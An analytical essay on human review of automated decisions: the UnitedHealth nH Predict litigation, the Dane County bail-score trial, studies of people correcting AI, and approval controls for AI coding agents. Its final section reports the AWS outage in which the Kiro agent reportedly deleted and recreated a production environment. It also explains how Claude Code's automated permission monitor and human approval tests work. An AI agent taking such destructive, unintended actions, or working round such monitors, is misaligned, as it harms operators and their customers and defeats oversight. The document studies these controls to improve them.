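On 13 February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of their seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. He let the other two continue, for breach of contract and for breach of the implied duty to deal fairly and in good faith, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). UnitedHealth promised in its policy documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions on the health care services you receive". A court can decide whether the company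 kept that promise without ruling on Medicare's standards.

Tunheim also excused the plaintiffs from completing Medicare's four levels of appeal. They alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and paid the few claims that got close to the end of the process, so hardly any could reach a court. Tunheim had to assume at this stage that the allegations were true, so his ruling does not establish that they are.

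The case now depends much more on who made the decisions than on whether they were medically right. A denial made by software might break this promise even if the patient was ready to go home. UnitedHealth has a strong reason to emphasise its physicians' control, because a bad denial might not break the promise if a physician made it. Showing that physicians were in control could defeat the claims, but they would then have to answer for any denial as poorly justified as Walter's.

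According to the opinion, UnitedHealth denied "any use" of nH Predict. The company's denial was narrower in its 2026 filing, where it described how coordinators use the tool but said nobody uses it to refuse coverage.

### The disputed figure on reversed appeals

The plaintiffs allege that over 90% of denials are reversed on appeal, and that UnitedHealth therefore knew nH Predict was inaccurate. Mealey's *Magistrate Rules On Discovery Motion In Suit Alleging Insurer Illegally Employs AI* (2026) quotes the complaint's description of this as a "90% error rate". But the figure covers only denials that patients appealed, which may be very different from the rest.

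Suppose naviHealth issues 10,000 denials, 200 patients appeal, and 180 of them win. Assume, too, that every appeal is decided correctly. The same results could come from very different numbers of wrong denials:

| Wrong denials among all 10,000 | Appeals by wrongly denied patients | Appeals by rightly denied patients |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 (90%) | 180 of 9,000 (2%) | 20 of 1,000 (2%) |
| 5,000 (50%) | 180 of 5,000 (3.6%) | 20 of 5,000 (0.4%) |
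| 1,000 (10%) | 180 of 1,000 (18%) | 20 of 9,000 (0.2%) |

The 90% figure describes all denials only if wrongly and correctly denied patients are equally likely to appeal. In the last row, wrongly denied patients are 81 times as likely to appeal, perhaps because their nursing homes encourage them when the case is strong. If instead the sickest patients are too ill to appeal, more than 90% of all denials could be wrong.

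The Hospitalist reports that 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but that rate cannot apply to nursing-home and other rehabilitation stays across Medicare Advantage. STAT reports that patients filed more than 227,000 fast appeals against the end of such care in 2022. If these were 0.2% of all decisions to end care, insurers would have ended it more than 113 million times in a programme with about 31 million members.

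"Error rate" is also the wrong name, because appeal reviewers judge whether a patient qualifies for coverage and do not test the software's prediction. Still, if UnitedHealth was losing 90% of appeals, it had good reason to check a random sample of unappealed denials.

### Reconstructing the decisions through discovery

In an American civil case, each side can demand relevant documents and written answers from the other before trial, a process called *discovery*. If they disagree about what must be handed over, a judge decides. The *Lokken* plaintiffs can therefore get a court order for such material, whereas Eticas could only ask the Spanish ministry for VioGén's data.

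UnitedHealth wanted to begin with the question of whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' cases. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2025), issued that September, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused to split discovery into two stages. By February 2026 the company had handed over nearly 55,000 pages, but the plaintiffs wanted more. Elkins ruled on seven categories of material on 9 March, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026):

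| Material | Compelled | Refused | Bearing on who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies and training | Nursing-home policies since 2017; analyses of nH Predict | Records on types of facility where the tool is not used; papers on general medical standards | Whether practice changed when the tool arrived |
| The tool's development | Its goals, design and use; names of its developers | Source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines | Whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' judgement |
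| Business records | naviHealth's purchase, as far as it concerned care after hospital; expected savings on that care | General revenue, profits and valuations | Whether the company planned on shorter stays |
| Investigations | Government inquiries into AI and care after hospital | Internal inquiries into other algorithms | What officials had already learned about the tool's role |
| Staff incentives | Evaluations, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors since November 2017 | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth staff | Whether departing from the estimate had a cost |
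| Oversight | Records and members of UnitedHealth's AI Review Board | | Who knew how staff used the tool |
| People involved | Staff who helped decide to end payment for 300 members of the proposed class; trainers on nH Predict | Names for the whole class, which would involve thousands of staff | Who can testify about individual decisions |

UnitedHealth had objected to handing over any records from before July 2019, when it started using nH Predict for its own plans. Elkins disagreed because the earlier records could show what changed. She cited an October 2024 Senate investigation, which found that the company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and the tool. The subcommittee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists. Because naviHealth's staff, procedures and software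 arrived together, it is impossible to tell from the increase alone which of them caused it.

The source code would help experts test the estimates, but not learn what staff did with them. Lawyers can learn more about how staff used the estimates by matching each patient's estimate with the coordinator's recommendation, the physician's decision and the date payment ended. The disciplinary records could show whether coordinators who approved more days were disciplined. Lawyers could also check whether medical directors approved more cases when coordinators began referring more, as careful physicians should. If the 300 class members are a random sample, independent clinicians could use their files to estimate how many denials were wrong, including those nobody appealed.

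In *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time*, Elkins (2026) gave UnitedHealth until 6 May to provide the staff names and the material on government investigations, and until 20 May to provide the disciplinary records. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), she set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for asking the court to certify the class and said the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

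Some of these dates may change. In August, UnitedHealth asked to add a "filed-rate" defence, which generally prevents courts from awarding damages that would alter prices approved by a regulator. The plaintiffs objected in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the deadline for such changes had passed more than a year earlier. On 1 September, Elkins allowed the change, gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts, and asked both sides to propose new dates for other deadlines (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026). Three days later, UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) again denied every allegation except where it stated otherwise. The court has not yet ruled on whether physicians or nH Predict made the decisions.

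## A randomised trial of risk scores given to judges

UnitedHealth introduced nH Predict together with other changes, which makes the software's own effect hard to isolate. Dane County, Wisconsin, avoided this problem by running a randomised trial. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, it gave judges a computer-generated risk score in a randomly chosen half of eligible bail hearings and withheld it in the other half. Any difference between the two halves should therefore come from the score or from chance.

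### How the trial worked

Soon after being arrested in Dane County, a person appears before a court commissioner, a judicial officer whom most papers on the trial call a judge. The judge can order a *signature bond*, which lets the person go free after signing a promise to return to court, or *cash bail*, which requires them to deposit money first. Some people pay the bail and are released. A few people with signature bonds stay in jail, for example because immigration authorities have asked to hold them.

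The score, called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), uses a person's age, criminal history and current charge, but not their race or sex. It rates the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and adds a warning flag if the risk of a violent crime is high. A second formula combines these ratings with local policies and resources to recommend either a signature bond or cash bail. The judge may ignore the recommendation.

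A clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival. Staff calculated the scores for every case, but only when the number ended in an even digit did they give the judge a printout of the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports that prosecutors could not steer a case into either group because only the clerk knew which number came next. In every case, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. Lawyers sometimes added details about the person's job, family or time in the county, none of which the software considered.

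The lawyers on both sides also saw the printout (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, a summary of the trial's final report). The trial therefore measured the effect of bringing the score into the hearing, including any effect on the lawyers' arguments.

The most detailed analysis is *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025). It covers the first arrests of 1,891 people during the study period, about 40% of the trial's cases. The researchers recorded whether each person missed a court date, committed a new crime or committed a new violent crime. They describe their results as an illustration of their method on interim data, so the final report is the better source on the trial as a whole.

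### How often judges agreed with the software

Because staff calculated a recommendation in every case, the researchers could also count how often judges agreed with recommendations they had not seen.

| Judge's decision | Score withheld (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, as recommended | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Cash bail, as recommended | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |
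| Signature bond, against a recommendation of cash bail | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Cash bail, against a recommendation of a signature bond | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |

Judges' decisions agreed with the printout in about 75.5% of cases when they saw it and in 69.9% when they did not. Seeing it therefore raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, gives 70% as the rate at which judges followed the scores they saw, but this is the rate of agreement for judges who had not seen them.

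The same comparison would help to interpret the Spanish police's 95% acceptance rate. If officers who had not seen VioGén's risk level chose the same level in 90% of cases, the software would have much less influence than the acceptance rate suggests.

Dane County's judges also overrode the software far more often than the Spanish officers did, mostly to be more lenient. When they had the printout, they gave signature bonds to 48% of the people for whom it recommended cash bail, and imposed cash bail on only 11% of those for whom it recommended a signature bond.

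By coincidence, judges ordered exactly 705 signature bonds in each group. The score affected who had to pay, but hardly how many people did.

### The outcome that nobody observes

Suppose a judge orders cash bail for a man who cannot pay, and he stays in jail. The bail was unnecessary if he would have returned to court and committed no crime, but nobody can find out whether he would have. If the judge instead releases him on a signature bond and he commits a crime, the police may rearrest him, which makes the mistake visible. A researcher who counted only visible mistakes would therefore favour judges who never order signature bonds.

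The judge's decision determines which outcomes become known, which statisticians call the *selective labels problem*. Ben-Michael and colleagues measure only the difference between the two groups in the number of unnecessary bail orders, which is possible without knowing the total for either group.

1. Call a person "safe" if they would commit no new crime on a signature bond. Because the case number decides who is in which group, both groups should have the same share of safe people, apart from random variation. Nobody knows what that share is.
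2. Every safe person gets either a signature bond, which is a correct release, or cash bail, which is unnecessary. In each group, the correct releases and the unnecessary bail orders therefore add up to the number of safe people.
3. Researchers can count the correct releases, because these people went free on a signature bond and committed no recorded crime.
4. If one group has more correct releases, it must have fewer unnecessary bail orders by the same number.

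In symbols, let *S* be the unknown share of safe people, and let *C*₀ and *C*₁ be the shares of correct releases without and with the score. Unnecessary bail makes up *S* − *C*₀ of cases without the score and *S* − *C*₁ with it. The difference is

(*S* − *C*₁) − (*S* − *C*₀) = *C*₀ − *C*₁

and *S* has disappeared.

In this invented example, each group has 1,000 people, and judges give signature bonds to 750 in each. Without the score, 560 of the 750 commit no crime and 190 do. With the score, 580 commit no crime and 170 do. The table shows how many bail orders are unnecessary for three possible numbers of safe people.

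| Safe people per 1,000 | Unnecessary bail, no score | Unnecessary bail, with score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 40 | 20 | −20 |
| 700 | 140 | 120 | −20 |
| 800 | 240 | 220 | −20 |

In this example, the number of unnecessary bail orders per 1,000 cases could be anything from 40 to 240 without the score, but the score always reduces it by 20. It also reduces wrongful releases from 190 to 170, so it prevents 40 mistakes in total.

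The first counts Imai and colleagues published allow a rough version of this calculation with real data. Without the score, 494 of 943 people (52.4%) went free on a signature bond and committed no new crime. With it, 503 of 948 (53.1%) did. Unnecessary bail therefore fell by about 0.7 percentage points. Wrongful releases fell from 22.4% to 21.3%, so mistakes fell by 1.7 points in total. However, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 points fewer mistakes to 5.5 points more.

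Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant difference, using slightly revised outcomes and adjusting for people's characteristics. They call their estimates "relatively precise", and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi infer that the technology is far from transforming criminal justice. That seems right, but preventing a mistake in one hearing out of twenty would still be worthwhile, and the rough interval excludes neither that benefit nor a similar amount of harm.

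The argument also depends on the score affecting people's behaviour only through the bail decision, which might not always hold. PBS Wisconsin describes a Dane County hearing for a man called Armstrong, who faced several charges and had missed a court date. With Armstrong in the room, Asmus, who was presiding, called it "a close call", ordered a signature bond and said he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment". If learning that the software favoured his release made Armstrong more or less likely to return to court, the two groups would no longer be fully comparable. This effect is probably small. A more serious concern is that judges who see the scores in half of their cases may learn to apply the software's criteria in the other half, which would make the score's effect look smaller than it is. The researchers report evidence that earlier cases did not influence later ones in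 this way.

### Judge alone, judge with score and score alone

The software never decided a case by itself, but the researchers could still estimate how well it would have done. Where the judge and the software agreed, both were right or both were wrong. Where the software recommended cash bail and the judge ordered a signature bond, the person's later behaviour showed which decision was right. This is unknown only where the software recommended a signature bond and the judge ordered cash bail, which happened in 89 cases in the group without the score.

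The researchers therefore calculated a range. It runs from the case where none of the 89 people would have committed crimes, so the software was right about all of them, to the case where all 89 would have, so the judge was right every time. The resulting range for total mistakes is about 19 percentage points wide, although combining the two groups' data narrows it.

| Comparison, for new crimes | Wrongful releases | Unnecessary bail |
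|---|---|---|
| Judge with score against judge alone | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Score alone against judge alone | Generally no significant difference | Significantly more with score alone |
| Llama 3 alone against judge alone | Generally no significant difference | Significantly more with Llama 3 |

The researchers asked Llama 3, an open large language model, to choose between a signature bond and cash bail. It received only the 12 characteristics that the PSA uses, so the result is weak evidence of how a more capable model would perform with the full case file.

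Whether the judge is better than the score overall depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues find that the judge is preferable if an unnecessary bail order is at least 1.78 times as bad as a wrongful release. Below that ratio, the data do not show which is better. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, in its 2024 preprint, reports thresholds of 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crimes. According to the published article's abstract, replacing the judge with the score "yields worse classification performance". The evidence supports this well for violent crimes, but for new crimes in general it holds only for someone who considers unnecessary bail considerably worse than a wrongful release.

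The researchers also looked for the best rule for when to show judges the score. The rule they found would show it only for people with the violence flag and relatively high ratings on both other risks. Even this rule would reduce mistakes by only one percentage point compared with never showing the score.

### Differences by race and sex

Showing judges the score did not significantly affect their mistakes about either white or non-white people. The final report also found no change in its measures of racial fairness.

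In these data, letting the score decide alone would have led to significantly more unnecessary bail and significantly more mistakes overall for non-white people than letting judges override it did. For white people, the comparison was inconclusive. The PSA does not use race, but its recommendations can still affect racial groups differently if their recorded criminal histories differ.

This may understate the problem. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out, studies of this kind measure recorded crime, which depends partly on police activity. If the police rearrest non-white people more readily for the same behaviour, some unnecessary bail orders against them will look correct in the data.

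Imai and colleagues found tentative signs that the score made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards high-risk men. Without the score, judges gave signature bonds to 79% of non-white women, and with it they gave them to 92%. For white women, the share was 79% in both groups. The data included only 154 non-white women, and a difference of this size in one of several subgroups can easily arise by chance.

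### Why the score changed so little

The final report on the whole trial found modest but statistically significant changes in judges' decisions. For people with a new-crime rating of 5, signature bonds fell from 58% to 45% when judges saw the score, and bail of $500 or less rose from 19% to 30%. But the two groups did not differ significantly in new crimes, violent crimes, missed court dates or days in jail before the case ended. In the group with the score, 28% of people committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the other group.

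Griffin and colleagues give two likely reasons, both of which they call best guesses.

The PSA may not have been good at distinguishing people by risk. People rated at high risk of missing court missed it only slightly more often than people rated at low risk. This estimate covers only people who spent at least one day out of jail, so it could be distorted if judges kept the riskiest people inside. But weak prediction would not be surprising. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six tools for bail decisions, including the PSA, in which a common measure of accuracy ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. This measure is the chance that a tool gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen person who reoffends than to a randomly chosen person who does not, so guessing would score 0.5.

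The bail decision itself may also have had little effect. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave on a signature bond but not with cash bail. The other 95% would behave the same way under either decision. If that is right, the 13-point drop in signature bonds for people with a rating of 5 would have prevented misconduct in about 0.65% of their cases (0.13 × 0.05). Even a perfectly accurate score could have achieved little more unless it identified the 5%. The PSA does not do this, because it estimates the chance that someone will offend, not whether bail would stop them.

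This also shows a weakness in how Ben-Michael and colleagues define a mistake. Suppose a woman would commit a crime whether she was released on a signature bond or after paying $300. Their method counts cash bail as the correct decision for her, although it costs her money and doesn't prevent the crime. They acknowledge that they consider only what would happen on a signature bond, because comparing both outcomes requires stronger assumptions.

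Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that Dane County would print the score for every eligible person in custody from 3 January 2020, four years before the trial's final report came out. The score did no measurable harm, but the county could not have known that when it made the decision.

### Overrides and blame in other courts

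Randomised trials in courts are rare, so most research on overrides uses existing records. Researchers can compare people just above and just below the cut-off for a recommendation, who should otherwise be very similar, or compare decisions before and after a court adopts a tool. Ben-Michael and colleagues' list of such studies includes Alex Albright's on bail decisions in Kentucky and Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac's on sentencing in Virginia. These studies can show how recommendations change decisions under ordinary conditions, but their conclusions depend on the groups being comparable.

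Virginia introduced a tool in 2003 that recommends alternatives to prison for low-risk offenders. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges often departed from its recommendations and that its influence declined over time. Age, marital status and employment predicted departures towards shorter sentences, while race predicted departures towards longer sentences for Black people. Judges may have had reasons that the records don't contain, but the pattern is a reason not to conclude from Dane County that overrides generally protect minorities.

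Judges also differ in how well they override algorithms. Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges, some of whom made better decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges were less likely to release people in cases with aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was a poor predictor of misconduct. An average across all judges, as in the Dane County analysis, may therefore hide differences between those who use a score well and those who use it badly.

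A recommendation might also change decisions by protecting judges from blame. If a judge releases someone against the software's advice and that person commits a crime, critics can say the judge ignored a warning. If the software recommended release, the judge can cite that advice in their defence. So a judge might follow a recommendation even when they learn nothing new from it.

The Dane County results are consistent with this, since judges who saw the score moved towards it whether it recommended release or bail. But judges who found the score informative would have done the same. An experiment could help separate the two explanations by giving some judges only the risk ratings and others a recommendation as well, because an explicit recommendation gives judges a better excuse than ratings alone.

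If scores do provide an excuse, they weaken one of the main arguments for leaving the decision to a judge. In a talk also called *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Imai (2025) suggested that people may want to hold "someone, rather than something, accountable". In Dane County, judges overrode the software in about a quarter of the cases in which they saw its advice, so they could disagree with it and can reasonably answer for their decisions. The people who designed and adopted the software also remain responsible for its recommendations, which were often too harsh.

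### Experiments on whether human review improves accuracy

The trial tested one tool in one county, and its judges had information that the software lacked. Reviewers have done worse in other settings.

Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* describes an experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova with 292 students at ETH, a technical university in Zurich. The students used short profiles to predict how well other people had done in a maths test. They could get advice from a statistical model or from other people, and the researchers chose the two sets of advice to be almost identical. Students chose the model 66% of the time when they could not change the advice, and this share was 7 percentage points higher when they could.

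But the students' changes reduced accuracy. Their catch rate, in terms of the review formula, was lower for large errors than for small ones, and when they did correct large errors, they made smaller changes. Unlike the judges in Dane County, they had no police report or lawyers to help them recognise a bad recommendation. People were more willing to use the model when they could change its output, so human review could help an organisation win acceptance for a model even if it made the results worse.

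The effort a correction requires can also matter. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had extracted from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Participants could accept a figure or mark it as wrong. Some also had to type in the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong, and they made fewer corrections and accepted more errors. A Spanish police officer who raises a woman's risk level has to arrange extra protection, which is far more work than typing a number, so the effect could be larger there.

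A bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference, and it did not matter whether the AI's first three answers were all right or all wrong. Participants' attitude to AI before the experiment was the strongest predictor of their performance, with sceptics catching more errors. The summary does not give the size of these effects. If a company hired only sceptics, they might also reject more correct outputs in other kinds of work.

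The evidence up to 2024 was discouraging. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), a meta-analysis of many experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, found that on average people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Neuroscience News' *When Human-AI Teams Thrive and When They Don't* reports that AI alone did better than the combination on decisions, while the combination did best on creative tasks such as writing. The experiments used older systems, so the averages may not apply to current ones. A particular reviewer with good information may also still help, as some of Angelova's judges did.

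Later research has focused on why combining human judgement with AI so often disappoints. Interviewed in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), the economist Alex Moehring described an experiment with more than 225 radiologists. The AI alone was more accurate than about three-quarters of them, yet giving them its assessments did not improve their accuracy on average. Their accuracy improved when the AI was confident and fell when it was uncertain.

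Moehring found two causes. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its assessment as independent evidence although it was based on the same X-ray. Judges could easily make the second mistake. The Dane County printout contained a person's criminal history and a score calculated from that history, so a judge who added the two together would count old convictions twice.

Radiologists and judges might learn to avoid such mistakes if they found out when they had been wrong. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that feedback on outcomes helps people judge both their own accuracy and the AI's. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi similarly report that members of the public predicted reoffending considerably better in experiments that gave them the right answer after each case than in studies without such feedback.

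Judges in bail hearings can get only part of this feedback. They may hear about a released person who commits a crime, but they cannot find out that someone who stayed in jail would have been harmless. If they learn only from the mistakes they can see, they will tend to become stricter. A court could partly correct for this by showing each judge how many of the people they released against the software's advice stayed out of trouble.

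## Permissions and approvals for AI coding agents

An AI coding agent is software that uses a large language model to carry out programming tasks by itself. A developer might type "speed up the checkout page", and the agent reads the code, edits files, and runs commands on the developer's computer or the company's servers until it has finished. A developer who supervises an agent may have to approve dozens or hundreds of actions a day, whereas judges in Dane County saw one recommendation per hearing.

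People control these agents at two main points. Before the work starts, someone decides which files the agent may open, which commands it may run, and which servers it may change. While it works, the agent can pause for the developer to approve a particular action.

Reviewing the finished code does not replace either decision. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that a command can delete data, and reading a file can expose secrets, without leaving a trace in the code. They cite surveys in which the share of developers using agents rose from 31% in 2025 to 59% in April 2026, although the second survey was smaller.

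### The AWS outage of December 2025

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that a customer-facing system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, had gone down for 13 hours in mid-December after engineers allowed Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, to make changes. The newspaper cited four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", roughly the servers and settings the system ran on.

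Amazon published a rebuttal the same month. The two accounts differ mainly in what they treat as the cause:

| | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Extent | A 13-hour interruption | A "brief" interruption to one service in one of 39 regions |
| Cause | Kiro deleted and recreated the environment | "User error": a misconfigured role gave the engineer "broader permissions than expected" |
| Kiro's access | The same permissions as the engineer | Users configure what Kiro may do, and by default it asks before acting |
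| Second approval | Not needed, though AWS would normally require it | Mandatory peer review added afterwards |
| Second incident | An outage involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer | No second event affected AWS |

In AWS, a *role* is a set of permissions that a person or program can use. The interruption affected Cost Explorer, a service that lets customers track their cloud spending, in a region in mainland China. Amazon said it received no customer inquiries about the interruption.

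Amazon accepts that an AI tool was involved in the outage but called this a "coincidence", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Amazon also accepts that there was a second incident, which a spokesperson told GeekWire had happened in a part of Amazon outside AWS. But an unnamed senior AWS employee told the Financial Times about at least two outages, both "small but entirely foreseeable", in which engineers let an agent resolve an issue without intervention.

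Neither side is an ideal witness. The newspaper's sources are anonymous, and Amazon sells agents like Kiro to its own customers.

### Could any tool have done it?

Amazon mainly argues that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool, or with an engineer working by hand. One way to test this is to ask which single change would have prevented the outage, as the investigators of the Tempe crash did, and then who could have made it.

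| Single change | Would it have prevented the outage? | Who could have made it |
|---|---|---|
| A role without permission to delete the environment | Yes, whatever tool the engineer used | Whoever configured the role, and whoever at AWS checks roles |
| Narrower permissions for Kiro than for the engineer | Yes, if they excluded deletion | AWS |
| A request for approval before the deletion | Only if the engineer read it and refused | The engineer, or AWS by making such requests compulsory |
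| Approval by a second engineer | Probably, if that person understood what Kiro was about to do | AWS |
| A less destructive solution from Kiro | Yes | Kiro's developers at Amazon |

The first row supports Amazon's position, because neither Kiro nor the engineer could have deleted the environment with a narrower role. But this only shows that the role was one cause of the outage. Kiro's choice of solution was another, because a less destructive one would have avoided the outage.

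The argument also treats an outcome that is possible with any tool as if it were equally likely with every tool. An engineer who deletes an environment by hand has to decide to delete it. In the Financial Times account, the engineers let Kiro make certain changes and the agent came up with the deletion. An overly broad role is more dangerous when an agent can use any of its permissions to solve a problem, including ones the engineer has forgotten. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permissions, recommends that tools distinguish between what an agent is allowed to do and what the user intended. The misconfigured role allowed the deletion, but neither account suggests that anyone intended it.

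Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures comparing incidents per thousand changes with and without AI, for changes of similar risk. Its reply needed that comparison to be convincing.

Almost everyone in the right-hand column works for Amazon. The company built Kiro, ran the service, employed the engineer and set the rules for access to *production*, the live systems that customers use. The user in "user error" was an employee with permissions that Amazon's own systems had granted, although the phrase usually suggests that a customer misused a product. Even if the phrase is accurate, Amazon is still responsible as the deployer.

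The engineer may also deserve some blame. Since Kiro asks for permission by default, the engineer had presumably either changed that setting or approved the deletion. Approving it without reading the request would have been careless. But it is not publicly known which of these happened, or whether the engineer had configured the role.

Afterwards, AWS made peer review mandatory for production access and trained its staff. The new rule shows that AWS could have required a second approval before December. It is not an admission of fault, because companies often add safeguards after accidents they don't blame themselves for.

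### The dispute over senior sign-off

A similar dispute began in March 2026 over Amazon's shopping website. The site had suffered four high-severity incidents in one week, according to Financial Times figures cited in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). A briefing note for a 10 March meeting mentioned a "trend of incidents", listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, and said that best practices and safeguards for new uses of generative AI were "not yet fully established". Ars Technica carried the newspaper's report in *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). CNBC later reported that the reference to AI had been removed from the document before the meeting, according to Fortune (2026).

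According to Tech Brew (2026), the new rule would require a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes by junior developers. Amazon called reports of new approval requirements "false". It said that none of the incidents involved code written by AI and that only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, it said, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. In the same statement, Amazon again described a weakness in its own controls, saying its systems had let the team's error have a broader impact than it should have.

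Even if the rule exists, it might not have stopped the wiki mistake. The engineer made the change personally, so a rule for AI-assisted changes would have applied only if the engineer had said where the advice came from. A senior colleague reviewing the change might then have known that the wiki was out of date. But senior engineers have limited time, and agents can produce code much faster than people can read it. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents' code.

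### One dangerous command among many prompts

The most direct measurement of how well people approve agents' actions comes from Anthropic, the maker of the coding agent Claude Code. Claude Code used to ask the user by default before it ran a command or modified a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August, new sessions on most individual and team plans would use an automated check instead. On 22 October, the company said it would extend this default to most of its Claude apps the following week.

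Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the check works:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later.
2. For most other actions, such as running a command, an AI model gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
3. If its answer is to block, the model looks at the same information again, reasons about it step by step, and makes the final decision.

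The model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which could make a bad action sound reasonable. When the model blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task. If the model blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

To compare this check with human approval, Anthropic used a planted-error test, as *EduPanel* did for an AI judge's ratings. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

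The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automated check blocked 937 (89%). The check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers blocked only six that the check allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

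Together, the check and the testers would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), hardly more than the check alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only six of the 116 (5%) that it missed. If the two had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of those 116. The commands that the software missed therefore seem to have been harder for people to recognise as dangerous too.

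People also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same. This is consistent with *approval fatigue*, in which people stop reading prompts closely because they have approved so many harmless ones. But Anthropic does not say whether the vendor randomised when the dangerous command appeared. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through quickly from the start, which would explain part of the fall.

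### Prompts and plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use, which Anthropic sees as a sign that many people click without reading. The planted-error test is much better evidence of this, because the approval rate alone, like VioGén's 95% acceptance rate, proves little.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting a task, compared with 3% of prompts for individual actions. A plan may be easier to judge because it describes in words what the agent intends to do, and the user sees one plan instead of fifty commands. But people also reject plans because they want a different design, so the difference in rejection rates does not measure how much better users are at spotting danger in a plan. A test with dangerous steps planted in plans could measure that.

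Prompts to approve a command often leave out what the reviewer most needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents harming people's files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let actions through automatically, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do to the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. A developer who sees only that command, like the loan officer who sees only "27%, refuse", lacks the information needed to judge it.

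In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers. This difference could easily be due to chance. Developers who inspected *diffs*, which show exactly what has changed in the code, were less likely to approve destructive commands and some other risky actions without looking closely.

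Developers who knew about the dangers did not seem to review agents' actions more carefully. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavy users may be more likely both to hear about incidents and to stop reading prompts, so hearing of a problem probably doesn't itself make people careless. However, the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey data are self-reported, and the sample does not represent developers in general.

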